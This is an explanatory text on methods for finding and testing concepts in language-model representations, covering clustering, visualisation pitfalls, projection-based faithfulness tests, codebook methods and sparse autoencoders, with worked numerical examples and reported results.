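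Changing K, the number of clusters, helps distinguish real categories from artefacts because arbitrary boundaries tend to move. On normally distributed data, k-means cuts at 0 when K = 2 and at about ±0.61 when K = 3, so the new middle cluster straddles the old boundary. A real category is more likely to stay whole or split into subtypes. This test works only for k-means, since Ward clusters always nest as K changes.

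A failure on another corpus is harder to interpret, because the category may be rare there. The second corpus has to contain enough of the same words for the comparison to be fair.

### How often would random clusters seem meaningful?

Dalvi and colleagues' figure of 87.1 percent meaningful clusters is hard to interpret without random groups for comparison. Korznikov and colleagues provide the closest comparison. They trained autoencoders on a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B, some fully and others with parts of the autoencoder held at or near their random starting values. GPT-4o-mini described each feature from text that activated it, and a second copy used the description to predict which of 100 passages would activate the feature. Guessing would score 0.5. Fully trained autoencoders averaged 0.90, and a version whose feature directions were kept near random ones averaged 0.87.

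The second number overstates how interpretable random features are. The directions only had to keep a cosine of 0.8 with their starting values, which allows a cosine of up to 0.6 with a direction perpendicular to the starting one. Two random directions in this model would typically have a cosine of about 0.02, so training could still move each direction a long way towards something meaningful. A stricter version chose at random which patterns activate each feature and kept that choice fixed. About 30 percent of its features scored above 0.7.

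Even this isn't the rate for random lists of words, because the vectors came from a trained model and the words furthest along a random direction may be related. People also didn't judge the features. The 87 percent result would remain strong if annotators accepted 30 percent of random clusters, but it would mean little if they accepted 80 percent. One could find out by mixing 100 random clusters and 100 clusters of static vectors into the annotation task without telling the annotators. The random clusters should match the real ones in size and word frequency. With 100 random clusters, the estimated acceptance rate would have a standard error of at most 5 percentage points.

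### Choosing layers, settings and examples

A researcher who tries 12 layers, five values of K and four ways of rescaling the vectors has 240 clusterings to choose from. Even if all were equally good and their scores differed only by independent random noise, the best score would be about 2.8 standard deviations above the average. Real scores are correlated, which makes this advantage smaller, but reporting only the best score still exaggerates the result.

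Seemingly minor choices, such as the wording of a prompt, can affect the results as much as the method does. Laurito and colleagues asked Mistral-7B whether claims were true, and the top principal component separated true from false claims with 66 percent accuracy. Adding instructions to take each claim literally and avoid common myths raised this to 79 percent. A classifier trained on labels scored 81 percent with either prompt, so the information was equally available under both but less prominent under the first.

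The choice of examples is the easiest to abuse. Korznikov and colleagues' autoencoders were partly random, yet their best features included one for future events and deadlines and another for kindness and positive traits. A paper that printed only these features would look convincing. Printing a random sample of clusters avoids this problem. Choosing the layer and K on one half of the data and then scoring the other half keeps that choice from inflating the score.

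### Misleading plots from t-SNE and UMAP

Many studies illustrate their clusters with t-SNE or UMAP, which arrange vectors on a flat map so that close neighbours stay close. Both methods can exaggerate gaps between clusters or show gaps that the original vectors lack. For each point, t-SNE sets a separate distance scale so that every point has roughly the same effective number of neighbours, called the perplexity. This spreads out dense regions and shrinks sparse ones. t-SNE also pushes moderately distant points far apart. UMAP links each point to a fixed number of nearest neighbours, then pulls linked points together and pushes others away.

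On a t-SNE map, a cluster's size indicates little about how varied its members are, and the distance between two clusters is an unreliable guide to how different they are. At low perplexity, t-SNE can also split pure noise into neat clumps. Running k-means on the map's coordinates instead of the original vectors builds these distortions into the results.

The map may also show something other than the model's own vectors. Michael and colleagues published UMAP plots with clear clusters for people in ELMo and dates in BERT. The points are scores from a classifier they had trained to recognise named entities, so the plots reflect that training as well as the models' vectors. This matters little in their case, because they measured agreement with the annotators' categories separately.

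A plot of the first two principal components is often less attractive than a t-SNE or UMAP map, but safer. Because it is a linear projection, a gap in the plot is also a gap in the data, though groups that differ in other directions may overlap. For t-SNE and UMAP, it helps to show maps for several settings and seeds, alongside a map of the same number of points drawn from a normal distribution with the same variances and correlations as the data. If that map also has islands, the islands in the map of the real data are not evidence of groups.

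## Testing whether the model uses the clusters

A cluster can be real, stable and easy to name but have no effect on a model's predictions, because the later layers may not respond to the directions in which the vectors vary most. Researchers check for an effect with a faithfulness test, in which they remove the cluster's direction from a vector, run the remaining layers and measure how much the output changes.

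### Removing a direction

The direction $v$ of a cluster is usually the average of its members. Orthogonal projection subtracts the part of a vector $h$ that lies along $v$:

$$h_{\perp} = h - \frac{h \cdot v}{\lVert v \rVert^2}\, v.$$

Suppose a film review has the vector $h = (3, 1)$, where the first number reflects the film's genre and the second the reviewer's opinion. A classifier computes the probability that the review is positive as $\sigma(2h_2)$, so genre doesn't affect it. Before we remove anything, the probability is 0.88.

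| Cluster direction $v$ | Vector after removal | Probability of "positive" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| (1, 0), genre | (0, 1) | 0.88 |
| (0, 1), opinion | (3, 0) | 0.50 |
| (1, 1), both | (1, −1) | 0.12 |

Genre makes up nine tenths of the vector's squared length. If other reviews are similar, k-means will probably group them by genre, and those groups will be real. But removing the genre direction doesn't change the prediction, while removing the opinion direction reduces the classifier to chance.

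In the last row, $h \cdot v$ is 4 and $\lVert v \rVert^2$ is 2, so the formula subtracts (2, 2). The review's opinion component was only 1, so it becomes −1, and the result looks like a negative review. The projection reversed the information instead of erasing it because the large genre component increased the amount subtracted. Contextual vectors often share a large common component, so real experiments can subtract too much in the same way. Subtracting the sample's average vector from both $h$ and $v$ before projecting reduces the risk.

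### What removal leaves open

If the output changes, something along the removed direction mattered, but that direction may encode several properties. For example, English subjects tend to come early in the sentence and are often animate, so removing the direction of a "subject" cluster may also damage information about position and animacy.

*How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (Canby, Davies and colleagues, 2024) measured this kind of damage in BERT. It used sentences such as "the boy with the keys ___ the door", where the model should prefer "locks" to "lock" because the verb agrees in number with the subject ("boy"), not the nearer noun ("keys"). An ideal intervention on the subject's number would change it fully (completeness) and leave the other noun's number alone (selectivity).

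Separate probes, trained on other data, check both requirements. If a probe assigns probability $p$ to "singular" after a removal, completeness is

$$c = 1 - 2\left|p - \tfrac{1}{2}\right|.$$

If the probe still assigns "singular" a probability of 0.8, completeness is only 0.4. Selectivity $s$ falls from 1 as the probe's predictions about the other noun change. Canby and colleagues take the harmonic mean of the two, $2cs/(c+s)$, so an intervention that does nothing gets a low score despite its perfect selectivity.

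No method was reliable in every layer. Methods that removed a property were far less reliable than counterfactual methods, which replace its value, for example by changing "singular" to "plural". The more reliable methods also had larger effects on BERT's answers, so a weak effect may mean that the intervention was poor. These measurements depend on probes and cover one task in one small model, but they suggest a better test for clusters. A researcher could move the vector towards the "plural noun" cluster, instead of deleting the direction of the "singular noun" cluster, and check whether the verb changes to match.

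If removing property A and removing property B change the output equally, the test cannot show which of them the model uses. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) calls this problem the Rashomon effect. If removing a property does not change the output, the model may still use that property, because it could recover the missing information from another direction or from the vectors of neighbouring words.

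### LACOAT

LACOAT, short for latent concept attribution, uses clusters to explain individual predictions. *Latent Concept-based Explanation of NLP Models* introduced it because a list of important words doesn't show which use of each word mattered. "Trump" can be a verb, a family name or part of a building's name, and the cluster that contains its vector can show which use is meant.

LACOAT first groups contextual vectors from the training data using Ward clustering, with 400 or 600 clusters depending on the task. For a new sentence, it finds the important tokens with integrated gradients. This technique moves the input in small steps from a vector of zeros to its real value and adds up each token's contribution to the model's score. LACOAT keeps the top tokens that together account for half of the total. A logistic regression classifier assigns each token's vector to a cluster, and ChatGPT,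 which doesn't see the model's prediction, then describes what the cluster and the sentence have in common.

The assignment step makes errors. On held-out vectors from BERT's last layer, the classifier chose the right cluster 84 percent of the time for part-of-speech tagging and 68 percent for sentiment. The right cluster was among its top five choices 99 and 94 percent of the time for the two tasks, so many of the errors are probably between neighbouring clusters.

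In a study with 50 test sentences, annotators judged the cluster relevant in 48 cases and helpful for understanding the prediction in 44. They found ChatGPT's description helpful in only 17. One negative review that BERT had classified as positive fell into a cluster of mixed reviews, which could alert a reader to a possible error. But an explanation can help readers without being faithful to the model.

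To test faithfulness, the study took the last-layer vector of the classification token, which represents the whole sentence. It subtracted the average vector of the most important cluster and ran the classifier on the result. As a control, it subtracted random vectors of the same length. These are the results for RoBERTa.

| Task | Accuracy, unchanged (%) | Cluster subtracted (%) | Random vector subtracted (%) | Predictions changed by cluster (%) |
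| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sentiment | 96.3 | 55.9 | 96.1 | 44.0 |
| Toxic comments | 91.6 | 51.8 | 91.9 | 46.4 |
| Inference between sentences | 87.7 | 82.1 | 88.1 | 8.8 |

The first two drops are less informative than they look. In the last layer, the most important token for sentiment is usually the classification token, so the cluster consists of the classification vectors of similar sentences. Subtracting their average may delete nearly everything in the vector, not just one concept. The classifier would then receive almost the same input for every sentence and give the same answer each time. If the two classes were equally common, it would be wrong about half the time, which fits the observed accuracies.

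The random control can't rule it out. In 768 dimensions, a random vector typically has a cosine of about 0.04 with any given direction, so subtracting one barely affects the classifier. Subtracting the average of a different cluster would be a much stricter control. The study suggests that the effect on the inference task is small because the relevant information is spread over several concepts.

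### Learning the clusters with a codebook

Ward clustering limits LACOAT to fairly small datasets. Yu and colleagues replace it with vector quantization, which learns a codebook of 400 vectors and represents every token by the nearest one. They call the method vector-quantized latent concepts, or VQLC.

A small encoder first turns the model's vector $h$ into $z$, using a linear map plus a non-linear correction. VQLC assigns $z$ to the codebook vector $e_j$ at the smallest Euclidean distance, and a decoder uses only $e_j$ to produce $\hat h$, an approximation of the original vector. Training minimises

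$$L = \lVert h - \hat h \rVert^2 + 0.25\, \lVert z - \mathrm{sg}[e_j] \rVert^2.$$

The first term rewards codebook vectors that preserve information about $h$. The second keeps the encoder's output close to its assigned codebook vector. The symbol sg marks $e_j$ as a constant, so this term adjusts only the encoder. Choosing the nearest vector is a discrete step with no useful gradient, so training passes the decoder's gradient to the encoder unchanged.

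The codebook changes by a running average instead. For each entry, VQLC tracks how many vectors it receives, $n_j$, and their sum, $m_j$. If $A_j$ is the set of vectors assigned to the entry in the current batch, the update is

$$n_j \leftarrow 0.99\, n_j + 0.01\, |A_j|, \qquad m_j \leftarrow 0.99\, m_j + 0.01 \sum_{z \in A_j} z, \qquad e_j = \frac{m_j}{n_j}.$$

Suppose the vectors are single numbers, with $n_j = 10$ and $m_j = 20$, so that $e_j$ is 2. If the next batch assigns ten vectors that average 3, $n_j$ stays at 10, $m_j$ becomes 20.1 and $e_j$ moves to 2.01. This is close to k-means, except that the centres move gradually and the encoder reshapes the space at the same time. An entry that receives no vectors for 100 steps can be restarted at one of the vectors that the codebook currently fits worst.

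After training, each concept's direction is the average of all encoded vectors assigned to its entry. The published formula for the faithfulness test removes this direction from $h$, but the direction lies in the encoder's space, which the loss does not force to align with the space of $h$. The linear part of the encoder is meant to keep the two spaces close.

### Costs and faithfulness of the three methods

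VQLC uses the least memory of the three methods. It used 2.5 gigabytes for 500,000 tokens from a Qwen model, compared with 17.5 for k-means and 229 for LACOAT's Ward clustering on only 200,000 tokens. These figures are only roughly comparable because LACOAT's is for main memory and the others are for GPU memory. VQLC saves memory by processing the data in small batches, and a batch version of k-means could presumably do the same. VQLC was also faster than LACOAT, processing 500,000 tokens in about nine minutes, while LACOAT took about three and a half hours for 100,000.

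To test faithfulness, Yu and colleagues projected the concept's direction out of the vector the model uses to make its decision and measured the change in the model's confidence. They fine-tuned RoBERTa on each task but only prompted Llama-2-7B and Qwen2.5-3B.

| Model | Task | VQLC | K-means | LACOAT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RoBERTa | News topics | 0.726 | 0.718 | 0.722 |
| RoBERTa | Film reviews | 0.493 | 0.499 | 0.484 |
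| RoBERTa | Toxic comments | 0.466 | 0.483 | 0.481 |
| Llama | News topics | 0.028 | 0.010 | 0.026 |
| Llama | Film reviews | 0.060 | 0.023 | 0.041 |
| Llama | Toxic comments | 0.123 | 0.050 | 0.080 |
| Qwen | News topics | 0.195 | 0.203 | 0.196 |
| Qwen | Film reviews | 0.090 | 0.063 | 0.063 |
| Qwen | Toxic comments | 0.168 | 0.157 | 0.167 |

The RoBERTa results are nearly tied, and the test may have reached its ceiling. When a model goes from near certainty to random guessing, its confidence falls by about 0.5 with two classes and about 0.75 with four, as in the news task. All three methods come close to those values. If every method reduces the model to guessing, the test can't be used to tell which one found the best concept.

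VQLC's clearest gains are on Llama, where its effect is more than twice that of k-means in every task. But the advantage depends partly on the measure. On news topics, removing the concept changed about 35 percent of Llama's predicted labels with all three methods, even though the largest change in confidence was almost three times the smallest.

On Qwen, k-means scores higher than VQLC for news topics, 0.203 to 0.195. Changing one VQLC setting made a bigger difference. When Yu and colleagues started the codebook from random values instead of widely spaced data points, VQLC scored 0.226 on the same task. Small gaps between methods therefore deserve little weight. This result is no reason to prefer random values, because the default start worked better in the other three comparisons they report.

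### Concepts that link two layers

Each transformer layer adds to the vector it receives, so neighbouring layers contain much of the same information. *Cross-Layer Discrete Concept Discovery for Interpreting Language Models* therefore trains its codebook to predict a higher layer from a lower one, for example layer 12 of BERT from layer 8. During training, the method picks at random among the five nearest codebook vectors, favouring closer ones, so that more of the codebook gets used. Its decoder is a six-layer transformer that also has access to the encoder's output before quantization. According to the study, this frees the codebook to hold high-level concepts. However, it also lets the decoder get information without using the codebook.

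To test the concepts, the study identified each sentence's most important token, looked up its codebook vector and projected that direction out of the sentence's vector. It then measured how accurately a small classifier, trained on the unchanged sentence vectors, classified the altered ones. The language model never processes the altered vectors, so a drop in accuracy shows that the classifier relies on the direction, but not that the model's own prediction does.

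By this test, the cross-layer method caused the largest drop in 5 of 12 combinations of model and dataset. LACOAT's clusters did so in 3, a codebook trained on one layer in 2, and two kinds of sparse autoencoder in 1 each. The study's most valuable contribution is an additional control that removes a codebook vector belonging to other tokens. The table shows the classifier's accuracy in percent.

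| Model and task | Nothing removed | Assigned concept removed | Another concept removed | Random direction removed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RoBERTa, film reviews | 87.8 | 5.9 | 62.0 | 81.9 |
| RoBERTa, news topics | 72.8 | 9.9 | 28.6 | 68.8 |
| BERT, film reviews | 82.5 | 53.1 | 77.6 | 82.4 |
| Qwen, film reviews | 87.3 | 61.1 | 70.6 | 87.5 |
| Qwen, news topics | 88.8 | 75.4 | 71.4 | 88.8 |

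The assigned concept mattered more than another concept in 8 of the 9 combinations tested. But for RoBERTa on news topics, removing the wrong concept caused a 44-point drop, compared with 63 points for the assigned one. Comparing the assigned concept only with a random direction would have greatly exaggerated how specific it was. The control may still be too lenient, since it favours codebook vectors far from the assigned one.

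With the altered vectors, RoBERTa scores 5.9 percent on film reviews, so it gives the wrong answer almost every time. Erasing all information about sentiment would leave accuracy near 50 percent, because there are only two classes. Overshooting would produce a score this far below 50 percent.

The 14 people who interpreted the study's word clouds guessed the model's prediction correctly 78 percent of the time with the cross-layer method. With LACOAT's clusters, they were right 54 percent of the time, barely better than chance for two classes. The test used only 19 sentences, but it doesn't depend on projection.

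### One label or several

All of these methods give each vector a single label, but "dogs" in "the dogs bark" is plural, animate and a subject. A clustering needs eight clusters to represent every combination of three yes-or-no properties, and 1,024 for ten. With fewer clusters, the most prominent properties determine the groups, and the labels leave out the others.

A sparse autoencoder can represent each property separately. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, give a common form, in which $a$ is the list of feature values:

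$$a = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{TopK}(W_{\text{enc}}(h - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{enc}})\big), \qquad \hat h = W_{\text{dec}}\, a + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

TopK keeps the largest values and sets the rest to zero, and training minimises $\lVert h - \hat h \rVert^2$. Several features can be active for "dogs" at once, so ten features could cover the ten properties. K-means resembles the extreme case in which exactly one feature is active, always with a value of 1.

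Yu and colleagues compared VQLC with an existing autoencoder for a Qwen model. In one version, they assigned each token to its most active feature, then averaged the vectors of all tokens assigned to that feature to get a direction. In another, they set the five most active features to zero. The table shows the change in confidence.

| Task | VQLC concept | Average for the top feature | Top five features set to zero |
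| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| News topics | 0.444 | 0.338 | 0.207 |
| Film reviews | 0.296 | 0.058 | 0.062 |
| Toxic comments | 0.304 | 0.093 | 0.327 |

VQLC usually has a larger effect than the autoencoder and uses fewer units. For news topics, it used 399 concepts, compared with the autoencoder's 1,834 top features. But assigning each token to one feature turns the autoencoder into a clustering method and discards its main advantage. VQLC also learned its concepts from the task's training data, whereas the autoencoder had already been trained. Setting features to zero is a fairer way to use the autoencoder. On toxic comments, this changed confidence slightly more than VQLC did, though it changed fewer labels. On a Gemma model, it also had a larger effect than VQLC on news topics.

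In the cross-layer study, removing autoencoder directions had almost no effect on Llama or Qwen, which the study attributes to concepts being split across many features. The removal method may also contribute. The autoencoder subtracts an average vector from its input before computing features, so its directions exclude most of what all vectors share. Codebook vectors include that shared part, and removing it causes damage unrelated to the concept. Centring the vectors first would make the comparison fairer.

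Autoencoders also need a different baseline, because they never reproduce $h$ perfectly and the error alone can change the output. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, therefore compare the output from the full reconstruction with the output from the same reconstruction minus one feature. They found that few features in Gemma-2-2B change the output in the same direction every time. Features linked to facts, such as which country a city is in, had fairly structured effects. Features active when the model copies or matches words within a prompt had effects that varied widely, since the right output depends on which word the model has to copy. Averaging over many sentences can hide such effects, and clusters may well have the same problem.

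Peng and colleagues argue that autoencoders are better at discovering unknown concepts than at acting on known ones. They cite an evaluation on 113 classification tasks in which a classifier trained on autoencoder features didn't outperform one trained on the model's own vectors. A researcher who already wants to find plural nouns should probably use an ordinary probe. Autoencoders, like clustering, are useful because they can find categories nobody thought to look for.

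### Continuous concepts and hierarchies

Some concepts don't divide into separate features. K-means cuts a ring of months into arcs, and an autoencoder breaks up such shapes too. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) examines how this happens in Llama-3.1-8B. A manifold here is a smooth curve or surface, such as a line of temperatures or a ring of weekdays. Ideally, a small fixed group of features would span the space containing the whole shape, and their values would change smoothly along it.

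None of the five types of autoencoder they trained achieved this. The autoencoders used many more features to reconstruct a shape than there were dimensions in the space it occupied, and individual features covered overlapping parts of the shape. For calendar years, some features responded to the final digit, so they were active once every ten years, while others indicated the decade. Anyone reading these features one at a time could easily miss that together they represent a timeline. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that this also explains why autoencoders trained from different random starts find different features, since there are many equally good ways to divide up a curve.

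The features that belong together often point in different directions, so clustering them by cosine similarity doesn't recover the shape. Bhalla and colleagues had more success using statistics on which features are active together and which exclude each other. This recovered known shapes for temperature and colour, and found a new one for the degree of measurement uncertainty in scientific text. The method is still unreliable when one feature serves several concepts.

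They also showed that the shapes affect the output. Moving a vector gradually from the average for "Wednesday" to the average for "Thursday" smoothly changed the model's word probabilities. Replacing one value with another is more informative than removing a direction, because researchers can predict which output should become more likely.

Hierarchies cause another difficulty. If an autoencoder has a general feature and a more specific one, the general feature should be active whenever the specific one is. Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, measure this as

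$$P(\text{general feature active} \mid \text{specific feature active}).$$

They found that absorption often breaks the rule. For example, a feature for tennis rackets may replace the feature for tennis on pictures of rackets, leaving the tennis feature inactive. In a milder form, the general feature weakens as the specific one grows stronger. Their experiments used images, so they don't show how common the problem is for grammar. In a language model, the analogous case would be a "noun" feature that is inactive for city names because a "city" feature already covers them. An experiment that removed the "noun" feature would then underestimate how much the model relies on nouns. Ward clustering can't fail this way, because every member of a smaller cluster also belongs to the larger cluster above it.

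### Regions with their own directions

Shafran and colleagues combine the two approaches. Their method, a mixture of factor analyzers, divides the space into regions but also learns ten directions of variation within each one. For a vector in region $k$,

$$h \approx \mu_k + W_k\, y,$$

where $\mu_k$ is the centre of the region, the columns of $W_k$ are its local directions and $y$ gives the vector's position along them. A vector can also belong partly to several regions, in proportion to how well each one fits. One region in Llama-3.1-8B covers films, and its local directions separate genres. Another contains the token "National", and its directions separate the contexts in which the word occurs. Vectors can thus share a main category and still differ in other recorded ways, which a hard cluster doesn't allow.

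To test whether the regions affect the output, Shafran and colleagues moved a vector part of the way to a region's centre:

$$h' = (1 - \alpha)\,h + \alpha\,\mu_k, \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1.$$

In most settings this steered the model's text towards the region's theme better than autoencoder features did, typically scoring about twice as high for coherence and fit to the concept. The method also beat a strong supervised method on five of eight tasks that involve locating the part of a vector that controls a known property. The steering result shows that the later layers respond when a vector moves towards a region. To establish that the model relies on that region when it processes ordinary text, a researcher would still have to change vectors that already lie there and see whether the predictions change.
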